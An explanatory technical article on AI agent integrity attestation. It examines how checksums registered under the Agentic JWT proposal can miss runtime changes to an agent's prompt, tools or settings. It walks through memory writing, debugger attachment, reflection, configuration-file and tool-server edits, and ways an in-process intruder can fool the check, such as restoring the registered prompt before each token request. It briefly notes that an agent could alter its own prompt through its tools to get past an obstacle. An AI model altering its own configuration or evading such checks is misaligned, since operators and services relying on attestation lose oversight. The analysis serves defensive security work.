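# Changing an AI agent's prompt or configuration after registration, and what integrity attestation can guarantee

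## What an AI agent consists of and what its registration records

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out, for instance by reading a file, querying a database or changing a line of code. These agents work inside code repositories, mailboxes and business systems, whose owners want to know which agent is connecting and what it may do. One way to establish this is registration, in which the operator records the agent's identity and approved configuration with a server that others trust before the agent starts work. In some designs the identity is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the configuration. But the running program holds its prompt, tools and settings as data, which can change without the record being updated.

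*Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) specifies a small agent, vulnerability-patcher-v1, to illustrate Agentic JWT, a proposed protocol for registering agents and authorising their actions. The document is a single-author Internet-Draft, not an internet standard. The agent patches software dependencies, which are packages that other people wrote. Most software relies on such packages and lists them in a file called a manifest. When someone finds a security flaw in a package, the software's maintainers have to move to a repaired version. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) describes a prototype with four cooperating agents, of which the patcher is the one that needs permission to write to the repository on GitHub, the code-hosting service. The patcher proposes a change and then merges it automatically, so altering its instructions can change the code.

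### The parts and where they live

The patcher works in a loop. The program assembles the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tool definitions and the exchange so far, and sends them to the model. The model returns either text or a request to call one of the tools with given arguments. If it requests a tool, the program runs the matching function, adds the result to the exchange and sends everything again. The model executes nothing itself, and the only part of a tool it receives is the definition, which contains a name, a description and a list of parameters.

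| Part | In the patching agent | Where it usually lives | In the default checksum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A hosted Claude model, identified by name | The model provider's servers | The name only |
| System prompt | Three sentences on role, task and checking | Disk, then process memory | Yes, as a template |
| Tool definitions | Read a manifest, check a package for known flaws, create a patch | Disk and process memory, or a tool server | Yes |
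| Tool code | The functions that do these three things | Disk and process memory, or a tool server | No |
| Settings | Temperature 0 (least random output), at most 4,096 tokens per reply | Disk, then process memory | Yes, if the operator includes them |
| Stored notes | None specified; another patcher might note which upgrades broke a build | A file or database | No |

The system prompt usually exists in at least two copies. A developer saves it in a file, and the program loads it into memory when it starts. From then on, the program sends the copy in memory to the model. Editing the file therefore has no effect until the program reloads it, and changing the copy in memory leaves the file unchanged. The same is true of settings and tool code. The patcher's prompt, for example, ends with an instruction to verify changes before committing them. If that instruction were deleted only from memory,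 an inspector who read the file would still find it there.

Other parts of an agent are outside the operator's control. If the agent uses a hosted model, the operator can name the model but has no copy of its weights to hash. Many agents also get tools from separate servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for offering tools, and sometimes prompts, to an agent. Goswami acknowledges that this creates a burden, since every update on such a server would require a new registration.

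### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns data of almost any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in the patcher's registration, accepts a message of up to nearly 2^64 bits and returns 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines SHA-256 in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). According to the standard, it is computationally infeasible to find a message that produces a given hash, or to find two different messages that produce the same one. Any change to a message, even to a single character, will with very high probability change the hash.

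Finding a second prompt with the same hash as a registered one is harder than finding any two prompts that share a hash. In the first case, each attempt has about one chance in 2^256 of succeeding, or roughly one in 10^77. In the second, the attacker can choose both prompts, and about 2^128 attempts should be enough because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of prompts tried. Goswami says SHA-256 provides 256 bits of security in both cases, which overstates the second. The error makes no practical difference, because 2^128 attempts are also far beyond any computer.

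Matching SHA-256 hashes prove, for all practical purposes, that two inputs were identical. They do not prove that the input was safe or that a running program is using it. They also do not identify who computed the hash, because SHA-256 needs no secret key and anyone with the same input gets the same value. Different hashes prove that the inputs differ, but a checker who has only the hashes cannot tell whether the change was a stray word or a new tool with permission to delete files.

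### How the checksum is built

An agent checksum applies this to the agent's configuration. Goswami sets out the computation in four steps:

1. Collect the agent's identifier, its prompt template, the name, description and parameters of each tool, and the settings.
2. Remove differences that should not count. The program trims spaces, makes line endings uniform and drops empty lines from the prompt. It also strips out parameters that agent frameworks add to a tool's signature for their own purposes.
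3. Put everything in a fixed order, with tools sorted by name and fields by key.
4. Convert the result to bytes and hash it with SHA-256.

In short:

checksum = SHA-256(canonical(identifier, prompt template, tools, settings))

where "canonical" stands for steps 2 and 3. The fixed order matters because JSON, the text format that holds the configuration, leaves the order of fields open. Two programs could write out the same agent differently and get unrelated hashes. The draft itself shows how easily this happens. Goswami's text prescribes RFC 8785, a standard form of JSON with no spaces between elements, but the sample code in Python puts a space after every comma and colon and also uses different field names. Two developers, one following the text and the other the code, would compute different checksums for an identical agent. Goswami names a similar slip, cleaning up the prompt differently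 on the two sides, as the most common cause of mismatches.

To register the patcher, the operator's application sends the full configuration to an authorization server, the server that decides who gets access. The server recomputes the checksum, refuses the request if another agent already has the same one, and stores a record under the agent's name. Somewhat shortened, and with a placeholder in place of a real hash, the record looks like this:

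```
agent_id:       vulnerability-patcher-v1
version:        1
checksum:       1111...1111   (placeholder)
prompt:         (full text)
tools:          (the three definitions)
public_key:     (the agent's public key)
registered_at:  (time of registration)
```

Suppose the operator raises the temperature from 0 to 0.7. The checksum changes to 2222...2222 (again a placeholder), with no visible relation to the old one, and the operator has to register the agent again. The server adds a record with version number 2 and compares against that record from then on. Goswami's sample record contains the full prompt and tool definitions but has no field for the settings, so the server could detect that something had changed but could not look up the old temperature.

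The checksum leaves out several parts of the agent by design. By default, at what Goswami calls the shallow level, it covers a tool's definition but not its code, so that developers can improve a function without registering again. At the optional deep level, the program also hashes the source code after removing comments and formatting, so any change of logic requires a new registration. The settings, including the model's name, are an optional field, and there is no field for stored notes.

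The prompt that the program hashes is mostly a template with gaps, as Goswami explains, which the program fills at run time with the user's words or the output of earlier tool calls. A patcher's template might leave a gap for the contents of a manifest. The hash would cover the words around that gap but not the manifest text that the model receives with them.

In *VET Your Agent* (2025), an agent's identifier is a hash of a written description of the agent. That description includes the data an outsider needs to check each component's output. But in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the identifier is the SHA-256 hash of the agent's public key. An operator could replace that agent's entire prompt without changing the identifier, because it identifies whoever holds the matching private key. Agent cards, which agents publish to describe themselves to other agents, are even weaker evidence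 of what an agent consists of. A signature ties a card to its publisher, but according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, no third party vouches for the contents.

### The token and who relies on it

Registration alone does not let the patcher change a repository. It also needs an access token, a short digital document that a program presents with each request as proof of permission. Agentic JWT builds on OAuth 2.0, the usual framework for such tokens on the web. An authorization server issues the token, and a resource server, here GitHub's, accepts it. JWT stands for JSON Web Token, a common format for signed tokens. An ordinary OAuth token represents a whole application, and Goswami adds an intent token that represents a single agent within it.

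When the patcher is about to call GitHub, a library inside its own process (Goswami's term is the client shim library) recomputes the checksum from the configuration it finds there. It sends the checksum to the authorization server, along with the agent's name, the permissions it wants and a required credential, such as the application's ordinary token. The server compares this checksum with the one in the latest record and refuses the request if they differ. If they match and the other checks succeed, it signs a token that lists the agent, its permissions, the service where they apply and the expiry time. In Goswami's example, the token allows the patcher to write to the repository and read vulnerability data, and it expires after 300 seconds. The token also contains the checksum, the registration number and the agent's public key, which GitHub could use to check that the sender holds the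 matching private key.

GitHub never receives the prompt. A resource server following the protocol verifies the authorization server's signature, the expiry time and the permissions, and confirms that a checksum is present. Comparing that checksum with a list of known agents is optional. The resource server therefore relies on a comparison that the authorization server made up to five minutes earlier, and the authorization server relies on a checksum that came from the agent's own process. GitHub does not support the protocol, so the prototype uses a proxy server in its place.

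### The vocabulary of attestation

Valid credentials do not establish an agent's integrity. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) observes in its taxonomy of machine identities that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model or running on a machine that someone has tampered with. Attestation is the established technique for verifying integrity, and it has its own terms, most of which are older than AI agents.

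A measurement is a hash of code or data, taken for comparison with an approved value called the reference value. For the patcher, the registered checksum is the reference value, and the checksum in each token request is the measurement.

In remote attestation, one machine gives another signed evidence of what it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three roles. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier checks it against reference values, and the relying party acts on the result. For the patcher, the attester would be the machine it runs on, the verifier would be a checking service, and the relying party would be GitHub. Evidence can include measurements of code and memory, and it describes the machine at the time of measurement.

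A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it as an environment in which outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code that is executing. Outsiders include the machine's operating system and its administrators, both of which can do all three on an ordinary computer. The consortium, an industry body, says a TEE provides these assurances "to a level" that depends on the product, and it excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

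The trusted base is the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. NIST's glossary calls it the *trusted computing base (TCB)* and defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy. For the patcher's checksum on an ordinary machine, the trusted base includes the authorization server, the shim library, the Python runtime that executes the library, and the operating system. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can reduce the number of components that must be trusted.

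### Threat T4

Goswami's paper lists twelve threats to systems of agents. The fourth, T4, is called "Runtime Code Modification" and is described this way: "Agent prompts, tools, or configurations are modified at runtime after successful checksum registration." The 2026 draft repeats the wording. Goswami gives three ways to make such changes. The first is memory injection, which here means writing directly into the running program's memory. The second is attaching a debugger, a developer's tool that can read and change a program as it runs. The third is reflection, the language features that let a program inspect and change its own objects. As a precedent, Goswami cites the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, which let attackers who controlled a logged message make the program load and run their code.

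Prompt injection has a separate entry, T5, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a file in the repository. The registered prompt, tools and settings can all stay unchanged. T4 covers changes to the configuration itself, and all three of Goswami's routes go through the agent's own process. But a hosted model, a tool on someone else's server or a file of stored notes can change without anyone touching that process.

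## How a running agent can be changed

An agent follows the copy of its prompt that its program holds in memory, so anyone who can change that copy can change the agent. There are several ways to do this, which differ in the access they require, what they leave on disk and whether anyone could detect the change afterwards. Most of the evidence is official documentation for Linux, Python and Java, which shows what those platforms permit for any program, but not how often anyone has used these features on an AI agent.

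### A toy example

This Python program is harmless, since its "agent" is only an object that holds one sentence and never contacts a model:

```python
from hashlib import sha256
from pathlib import Path

def fingerprint(text):
    return sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

class Agent:
    def __init__(self, prompt):
        self.prompt = prompt

file = Path("prompt.txt")
file.write_text("Greet visitors in English.")

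agent = Agent(file.read_text())
recorded = fingerprint(agent.prompt)              # registration

agent.prompt = "Greet visitors in French."        # runtime modification

print(fingerprint(file.read_text()) == recorded)  # True
print(fingerprint(agent.prompt) == recorded)      # False
```

The program saves a prompt to a file, loads it into an object and records the prompt's hash, which stands in for registration. The next line gives the object a different prompt. The first comparison prints True because the file hasn't changed. The second prints False because the text the agent would send to a model no longer matches the record. An auditor who hashed only the file would wrongly conclude that the agent was still following its registered prompt.

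The change took one ordinary assignment, and Python does not log assignments. When the program stops, no trace of the change remains, because the French prompt existed only in memory. An agent restarted from the file will greet visitors in English.

That assignment has to happen inside the agent's process, which is the running program and the memory the operating system has set aside for it. Code already in the process can make the assignment directly. Anyone else has to write to the process's memory from outside or get the process to run code for them.

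### Process-memory writing

Operating systems keep the memory of different processes separate, but they also provide official ways for one process to access another's memory. On Linux, a program can copy data straight into another process with the system call process_vm_writev. According to the Linux man-pages' *process_vm_readv(2)*, this call is meant for passing messages quickly between programs. According to *proc_pid_mem(5)*, also in the Linux man-pages, Linux presents each process's memory as a special file. Nakryiko, in an addition to the kernel's documentation, writes that this file requires stronger permission than the files alongside it because it allows writing as well as reading.

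Someone with the necessary permission could overwrite the patcher's prompt in this way without changing any file on disk. They would have to find the prompt's text in memory. Linux also does not guarantee that a transfer happens all at once, so the agent might read a prompt that was part old and part new. The change would last until the process ended or the program loaded the prompt again.

The permission is the one that a debugger needs. Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic (2024), in *PEP 768*, a proposal for a new Python debugging interface, summarise the rules on three systems:

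- On Linux, the writer typically needs to be root, the administrator account, or to hold CAP_SYS_PTRACE, a single privilege that an administrator can grant separately. Less strict distributions let any process write to another that runs under the same user account.
- On macOS, only root and programs with a special entitlement from Apple have access by default.
- On Windows, the writer typically needs to run as the same user or hold suitable privileges.

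Linux does not log these writes by default. An administrator can configure its audit system to record the calls, but has to do so before the change happens.

### Debugger attachment

Besides writing to a program's memory, a debugger can pause the program and resume it. Linux provides this through ptrace, short for "process trace". According to the Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, one process can use it to observe and control another and change its memory. Someone could pause the patcher between two steps, remove the instruction to verify changes from its memory and let it continue, all without changing the prompt file. While the debugger is attached, Linux shows its process number in the target's status file, but that entry returns to zero once the debugger detaches.

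Linux traditionally allowed any program to attach to any other program of the same user. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page explains that an attacker who took over a user's chat program could attach to that user's browser, or to the program that holds their login keys, and extract more credentials. An agent that runs under a developer's own account faces the same risk from any other program the developer runs.

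Yama is an optional security module that narrows this down. Its setting, ptrace_scope, has four values:

| Value | Who may attach to a running process |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any process of the same user, with exceptions for programs that refuse or that have held special privileges |
| 1 | A process that started the target, directly or through others, or a debugger that the target itself has named; also any process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE |
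| 2 | Only a process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE |
| 3 | No process, and nobody can change the value afterwards |

Changing the Yama setting requires CAP_SYS_PTRACE. Individual programs can also refuse debuggers, as ssh-agent, which holds login keys, does. According to the Linux kernel documentation, many programs do not. A strict Yama setting also restricts writing to process memory with process_vm_writev, because that call depends on the same permission check.

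Containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine, usually add a further barrier. Python's current official page, *Remote debugging attachment protocol*, tells developers who want to debug inside a container to grant it the tracing privilege explicitly. It also explains how to relax Yama until the next reboot, but warns developers to do this only in trusted environments. A developer who relaxed Yama to investigate one fault and forgot to restore it would leave every agent under the same account open to attachment by the developer's other programs.

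Python has had a built-in interface for external debuggers since version 3.14. Previously, the few tools that could attach to a running Python program used a general-purpose debugger to inject code, which could crash or freeze the program if it ran at a bad moment, such as during memory allocation. With the new interface, an outside tool can give a file to the Python interpreter, the program that executes Python code, and the interpreter runs it when it is safe to do so. The code in that file has the same access as the agent's own code, so it could make the assignment in the toy example.

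Galindo Salgado and colleagues argue that the interface creates no new security problem, because only a process that can already write to the target's memory can use it. They also made it accept a file path instead of code, so that an attacker who can write to memory but cannot create files gains nothing. They are right about access, but the interface makes the change easier for those who already have access, because it requires less expertise than the old method and removes the crashes that might have alerted an operator.

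An operator can turn off Python's remote debugging feature by setting the environment variable PYTHON_DISABLE_REMOTE_DEBUG or starting Python with -X disable-remote-debug, and whoever builds Python can leave the feature out with --without-remote-debug. If the feature stays on, the interpreter raises an audit event before it runs a file supplied through it. A monitoring function the operator has installed can record the event or block the code, but without one the event leaves no record. Turning the feature off doesn't affect general-purpose debuggers, so an operator who wants to block those still needs the operating system's restrictions.

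### Reflection

Code inside the process can change the agent without a debugger, and in Python it can reassign functions as easily as prompts. Suppose a package that the patcher loads replaced the function that checks for known flaws with one that always reports none. The tool definition sent to the model and the source file on disk would stay the same, and so would Goswami's default checksum, because it leaves out tool code.

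Python has no general setting that prevents this. Developers can declare some objects "frozen", which makes ordinary assignments to them fail, but this mainly catches mistakes, and other code in the process can bypass it. Python's debugger settings do not help either, because this kind of change does not involve a debugger.

Java's developers have been restricting comparable features for years and describe the work in JDK Enhancement Proposals (JEPs), which set out changes to the Java Development Kit (JDK). Java's `final` keyword is supposed to guarantee that a program assigns a value only once, so a developer might reasonably use it for a prompt, but reflection breaks the guarantee. *Quality Outreach Heads-up* (2026), a notice from Oracle's Java team on Inside Java, includes a short program that prints "element" from a final field, changes the field through reflection and then prints "new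 element".

Java has allowed this since JDK 5 because some libraries needed it to rebuild stored objects. *JEP 500* (Pressler and Buckley, 2025) calls that decision a poor choice in retrospect. Since JDK 26, such a change still succeeds, but the Java runtime prints a warning that identifies the code responsible. It prints at most one warning for each module, a named bundle of code. An application that does not use modules gets only one warning in total, according to Inside Java. A harmless library could therefore trigger that warning at start-up, and a later change to the prompt would produce none.

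Operators have better options, but they must choose them when they start the program. With the option --illegal-final-field-mutation=deny, an unauthorised change fails with an error. Java's Flight Recorder, a built-in logging tool, can record every such change, along with the field's name and the chain of calls that led to it. Developers can also store the prompt in a record, a simple type of data object whose fields reflection already cannot change. These measures cover only final fields. If the prompt is in an ordinary field, code with access to that field can change it without warning.

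In Java, "agent" has an older meaning unrelated to AI. It is a component that can alter a program's code while the program runs. Monitoring tools use agents to measure performance. Originally the owner of an application had to name its agents on the command line at start-up, but JDK 6 let tools load them into a program that was already running. Pressler and Buckley (2023) explain in *JEP 451* that some libraries exploited this by posing as monitoring tools and connecting to the program they were running in. By default, JDK 9 stopped a program from connecting to itself, so some libraries started a second Java process that connected back to the first.

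Since JDK 21, the Java runtime has printed a warning whenever a tool or library loads one of these components late. JDK 21 can also log the event in a Flight Recorder recording, according to *New candidate JEP*, Bateman's (2023) message to the Java developers' mailing list. The option -XX:-EnableDynamicAgentLoading forbids late loading. Restarting the application undoes any changes made by a component loaded late, but it also erases the evidence in memory.

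Both restrictions are still only warnings in late 2026. *JEP 500*, a set of slides on the proposal by Buckley (2026), describes three phases for final fields: a warning, then an error by default, and then the removal of the temporary option that softens the error. Only the first has arrived. Java 27 came out on 15 September 2026, and none of the nine features listed in HappyCoders' *Java 27 Features (with Examples)* tightens either restriction. Nor do any of the features planned for Java 28, due in March 2027, that appear in InfoQ (2026) or in nipafx's *Java 28* (2026), a September presentation from Oracle's Java team. Many organisations stay on JDK 25, the latest version with long-term support, which warns about late-loaded components but not about changes to final fields.

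Even when finished, the restrictions would not make a Java program tamper-proof. Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold (2023), whose *JEP draft* sets out the policy behind both changes, acknowledge that the Java runtime cannot stop an external debugger, or native code, which runs outside Java's rules, from altering a program's data. They leave the protection of files and memory to the operating system or a container around the program.

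### Routes that need no access to memory

The simplest way to change an agent is often to edit the file that contains its instructions. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists this as technique AML.T0081 in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, the technique's entry in MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, lists changes to the system prompt, knowledge sources and the settings of connected tools. An attacker could also switch off a control that makes the agent wait for human approval. The change persists across runs and affects every agent that shares the file. The entry gives no figures on how common the technique is.

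MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Configuration* names several agent configuration files, including mcp.json, which lists an agent's tool servers, and .claude/settings.json, which holds settings for Anthropic's coding agent. Some can be stored in a project's folder, next to the code the agent works on. Anyone who can write to one of these files, or to the repository the operator copies it from, can change it without root access or a debugger.

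When someone edits the configuration file, its hash immediately stops matching the registered one, but the agent keeps its old prompt until the program reloads the file. This is the reverse of the toy example, where the prompt changed in memory and the file on disk stayed the same. Some programs reload the file only when they start, while others watch it and reload it as soon as it changes. A restart puts the edit into effect, whereas it would remove a change made only in memory. An edit to the file also leaves a better trace, because the altered text remains on disk. If the file is under version control, its history shows what changed and under whose account. The main restrictions on such edits are file permissions or a container in which the configuration is read-only.

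Some operators keep the prompt in a remote store, and the agent fetches it at start-up or before each task. Staff can then revise the wording without installing a new version, but anyone with an account that can edit the store can also change the agent. The local files contain only the prompt's address, so their hashes stay the same when the prompt changes. Any trace would be in the store's own history, if it keeps one. Operators can limit the risk by restricting who may edit the store and by having the agent request a fixed version of the prompt rather than the latest. MITRE D3FEND's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* mentions both files and configuration dashboards as places an intruder might look, so a stolen dashboard password may be enough to change the agent.

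A third party that serves tool definitions over MCP can change a description or parameter without touching the operator's machine. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* treats this as a separate technique. Planting false entries in an agent's stored notes also has its own entry, MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, and is unrelated to writing to process memory, despite the similar name.

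### Who could make the change

How much these restrictions help depends on whether the attempted change comes from an outside intruder, other code in the same process, the operator, or the agent itself.

An outside intruder must first gain access, for example by taking over another program on the machine or stealing a password for the prompt store. The operating system's restrictions work best against this kind of attacker, but they need to cover the files as well as the process. Suppose an intruder controls a chat program that runs under the same account as the patcher, and Yama is set to 1. The chat program cannot attach to the patcher because it did not start the patcher. But if the account can write to the patcher's configuration file, the chat program can edit that file, which is easier than attaching a debugger, and the change will take effect at the next restart.

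Other code in the same process can make the assignment in the toy example directly, without further access. A typical agent loads dozens of packages, each of which brings in others, and Pressler and colleagues observe that a developer may not know that a given library is present. Yama does not prevent such changes, because no process is accessing another. Java's stricter settings would stop some of them, but Python has no equivalent. An intruder who gets code into the process through a flaw, as attackers did with Log4j, can make the same changes. Running third-party tools in a separate process, under a different user account, removes this route for those tools, but the packages that the agent itself loads remain in its process.

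The operator can use every route described above and controls most of the settings that restrict them. Using these routes is usually legitimate, since an operator may need to correct a faulty prompt at once or attach a debugger to find out why an agent has stopped responding. Java's policy explicitly leaves the decision to the application's owner or whoever deploys it, and its developers regard a tool that a human attaches with the proper credentials as approved. They also admit that they have found no simple, automatic way to tell such a tool from a library that imitates one. The operator's powers are not a problem for an operator who wants protection from intruders, but they are for an outside party such as GitHub, which would rely on the registered checksum without controlling the machine. Local settings cannot assure that party that the operator has not changed the agent.

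The agent can also change itself through its tools. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent* notes that agents often have tools that execute shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A user, a prompt injection, or the model's own attempt to get past an obstacle in its task might prompt such a command. Normally a shell command runs as a new process under the agent's account. With Yama at 0, that process could attach to the agent. At 1 it could not, because a process can then attach only to processes it started, and here the agent started the command. But Yama does not restrict writing to files, so the command could still edit the agent's configuration. A tool that runs Python code inside the agent's own process could change the configuration with a single assignment, without editing a file. An operator can prevent both by running the tools in a separate process under an account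 that has no permission to write to the configuration.

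## Why a checksum taken at registration does not protect a running agent

Recording an agent's checksum has no effect on the agent. The program that sends the prompt to the model doesn't check the record, so if someone changes the prompt, the program sends the changed version. The record helps only if someone hashes the agent again and compares the two values. Even then, the comparison can miss a change, depending on when the second hash is taken, which copy of the configuration it describes, who reports it and what it covers.

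Agentic JWT is a good design to examine because it lists runtime modification as a threat (T4) and rechecks the checksum each time an agent requests a token. Goswami published the first version of the draft on the IETF's Datatracker on 31 December 2025. The latest version is dated 27 June 2026 and expires on 29 December 2026. Both versions include the same two safeguards against T4.

### Four gaps

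One limitation is that a hash describes the configuration only at the moment it was computed. If the patcher registers at nine o'clock and at ten an intruder deletes its instruction to verify changes, the record still describes the nine o'clock prompt. Frequent rechecking shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed, but there is always some delay between a check and the action that relies on it. Security engineers call this check-to-use gap TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use".

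A checksum can also fail to protect the agent because the program that computes it may read a different copy of the prompt from the one the agent uses. In the toy example, the file's hash still matched after the object in memory had changed. Moving the check into the process helps, but a process can also hold several copies: the template it loaded at launch, the object that the agent's software works with, and the finished request, which is the only one that reaches the model.

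The third gap arises when the agent's own process computes the hash and sends it to the server. An intruder who has changed that process can also change what it sends. This doesn't require breaking SHA-256, because any program that has a copy of the registered hash can send it.

A hash also cannot detect a change to anything left out of its input, such as a tool's code or the notes an agent keeps between sessions.

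Closing one gap can leave the others open. For instance, hashing the prompt file every second would not reveal a change made only in memory.

### Agentic JWT, step by step

The authorization server computes the checksum itself at registration, which ensures that the hash matches the text it received. But the server cannot observe the machine where the patcher will run, so it cannot verify that the patcher will use that text.

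The shim library recomputes the checksum inside the agent's process before each token request. In the sample code in Goswami's draft, one function fetches the agent's current specification and another hashes it. The sample does not show where the first function gets the specification. A changed prompt will alter the checksum if that function reads the object from which the program builds its requests, but not if it reads a copy saved at launch.

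The 2025 paper is inconsistent about when the checksum is computed. In its list of safeguards, Goswami writes that the library computes a fresh checksum whenever an agent requests a token. But in the discussion of technical constraints, the program computes the checksums at start-up and later "extracts the computed checksum" through a class or function present at both times. Read literally, the second description means that the program looks up an old value, which a change made after launch would not affect. Whether the prototype can detect T4 depends on which description is correct.

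If the checksum in the request differs from the registered one, the server returns the error agent_checksum_mismatch instead of a token, and the draft recommends that it log the event. This catches some changes, such as when a developer edits the patcher's prompt and forgets to register it again. It also catches an intruder's edit to the configuration file, once the program has reloaded the file, as long as the library still works properly and reads the new text. But the server only compares two strings and never receives the configuration itself.

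If the strings match, the server issues a signed token that contains the checksum. Signing protects a token from alteration but doesn't hide its contents, so GitHub and anyone with access to a log that stored the token could read the checksum. Goswami nevertheless treats the checksum partly as a secret. Under the draft, operators should let only the authorization server read the stored checksums, and should compare them in constant time so that an attacker can't work out a value by measuring how long the comparison takes. These precautions can't keep the checksum secret from services that receive it in every token.

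The 2025 paper concludes that external attackers cannot obtain tokens even if they know an agent's checksum, because a token request also needs a credential. That is right for an attacker who has only the checksum, but it does not cover an intruder who can write to the patcher's memory, because the process already holds the credential and the private key.

### The proposed answers to T4

The 2025 paper lists four safeguards against runtime modification: recomputing the checksum, checking the library itself, keeping versions of each registration, and hashing the prompt template. It also mentions an optional profile for trusted execution environments. Against T4, the draft lists only recomputing the checksum and hashing the prompt template, and it describes the hashing more broadly, as validation of the agent's inputs and the model's outputs.

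Recomputing the checksum works if the library reads the copy of the configuration that the agent uses and nobody has altered the library. An intruder with access to the process's memory can break either condition. In Python, other code in the process could use reflection alone to replace the function that computes the checksum with one that always returns the registered value.

The library's self-check is supposed to prevent this. The library hashes its own code and sends the result in the X-Shim-Checksum header. The authorization server shares a list of official releases and their hashes with resource servers at a standard web address. According to the paper, this guarantees that the library "cannot be updated or modified to change behavior", but a modified library can send the hash of an official release. The header could still reveal an outdated or accidentally damaged library, or tampering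 by someone who didn't know about the check.

Goswami labels the agent's application untrusted and the library inside it trusted, and calls the library tamper-proof. But the application and the library run in the same process, and on an ordinary machine neither Python nor the operating system enforces a boundary between them.

Versioning would let an investigator find out after an incident which prompt was registered on a given day. But it would miss the unregistered changes that T4 covers, because a new version appears only when someone registers a change.

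Versioning also makes the right to register valuable to an attacker, because the server always compares against the latest version. The draft does not require anyone to review a new prompt before the server accepts it. If an attacker registered an altered prompt under the patcher's name, the altered agent would pass every later comparison with its true checksum. The reference implementation therefore requires an administrator-level token for registration. Goswami also suggests automating registration as part of software deployment, which would let anyone who controls the deployment system set the reference value.

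Hashing the prompt template covers the fixed words of the prompt, and a list of permitted substitutions limits what can fill its slots. Goswami acknowledges a check-to-use gap, because the program fills the slots after hashing the template, and it is hard to tell a legitimate substitution from a prompt injection. Goswami says the system is designed to accept legitimate substitutions and reject injections, but has yet to be tested across a range of real situations. A list of permitted values should work well for a slot that takes a version number, but it can do much less for one that takes the whole text of a file. In any case, the rules offer little protection against T4 if the program applies them inside the process that the intruder has changed.

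The trusted execution environment (TEE) profile might address that weakness, since it would add hardware that the agent's process does not control. But Goswami mentions the profile only in the paper's list of contributions, claiming that the library and the profile together detect impersonation inside a process with less than 2 milliseconds of overhead. Goswami does not say what the hardware would measure, who would verify the result, or whether the prototype used it.

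To test the protocol, Goswami reproduced the listed threats against the patching system twice, first with ordinary OAuth tokens and then with intent tokens. Goswami reports that the prototype blocked 100% of threat requests, but defers the full results to a later journal article. The paper doesn't include the number of requests or describe how an agent was modified for T4. If the library computes a fresh checksum, a test that changed the prompt but not the library should produce a mismatch. That result would be little evidence of how the protocol handles an intruder who also changes the library. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence on runtime modification.

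### What even an honest checksum misses

Even if the library is intact, reads the right copy and reports accurately, some changes would leave the checksum the same. The default version, for example, ignores tool code.

In Goswami's sample code, the optional deep version hashes a tool's source text, which Python normally reads from the file on disk. Python runs a separate object that it compiled when it loaded the file, and other code in the process can change that object without changing the text. The deep version also covers only the functions that a developer has marked, not the other functions they call. If the patcher's lookup function relied on a package to compare version numbers, a change in that package could make a vulnerable version appear repaired without changing the deep checksum.

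The clean-up before hashing can hide changes too. The sample code removes the spaces at the start of every line of the prompt. Consider this fragment:

```
In test repositories:
    merge without approval
    delete old branches
```

If someone removed the indentation from the last line, a model could take it as a general instruction to delete old branches in any repository. The checksum would not change, because the program removes indentation before it computes the hash.

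Tool definitions have a similar weakness. The program leaves framework parameters out of the checksum, but it recognises them only by names such as config, metadata and tags. A tool might have a genuine parameter called metadata, and a developer could add or remove it without changing the checksum. These rules keep harmless formatting differences from locking agents out, but the program cannot detect any change they exclude from the checksum.

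### How many calls can follow a change

The time gap is the easiest to put into numbers. A token in the draft's example lasts 300 seconds. Suppose the patcher makes one call a second, reuses its token until it expires, and then requests another. If an intruder changes the prompt just after the server has issued a token, 300 calls can follow before the next comparison. In general:

calls before the next check = calls per second × seconds left on the token

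If the change is equally likely to happen at any moment, the average is 150 calls. The draft recommends token lifetimes of five to ten minutes, and a ten-minute lifetime doubles the maximum to 600 calls. A single call could do damage if the agent merges code automatically.

Revoking a token early would reduce these numbers. The token contains a registration number, which lets an operator revoke every token issued under that registration. But someone must first notice the change, and the draft makes it optional for resource servers to check whether an agent has been revoked. A server that checks only the signature, expiry time and permissions would keep accepting the revoked token.

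The calculation also assumes that the change is still in place at the next check. If the intruder changes the prompt at a random moment and restores it 30 seconds later, the chance that a check falls within that time is 30/300, or 10%. Because the agent's own program triggers each check, an intruder inside the process could restore the registered prompt just before every token request and replace it again afterwards. The server would then never detect a mismatch, however many calls the agent made under the altered prompt.

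The table compares four schedules for checking an agent that makes one call a second. It assumes that each check is honest and complete, and that the change stays in place.

| When the check happens | Most calls that can follow a change |
|---|---|
| At launch only | All calls until the next restart: 86,400 in a day |
| At the start of each task | All remaining calls in the task: 3,600 if it lasts an hour |
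| At each token request, every 300 seconds | 300 |
| At every call | The call already under way |

A check at launch can catch edits to the configuration file, because such edits often take effect only when the program restarts. In Goswami's design, the library confirms at start-up that every agent matches its registration. But a launch check alone cannot catch a change made only in memory, because the change happens after one check and the restart that triggers the next check erases it.

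Checking at the start of each task suits agents that do short, separate jobs, but it is less useful for agents with long-running tasks. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports observing tasks that took thousands of steps. It also warns that an agent able to run code can modify its own prompt during a task, which a check at the start would miss.

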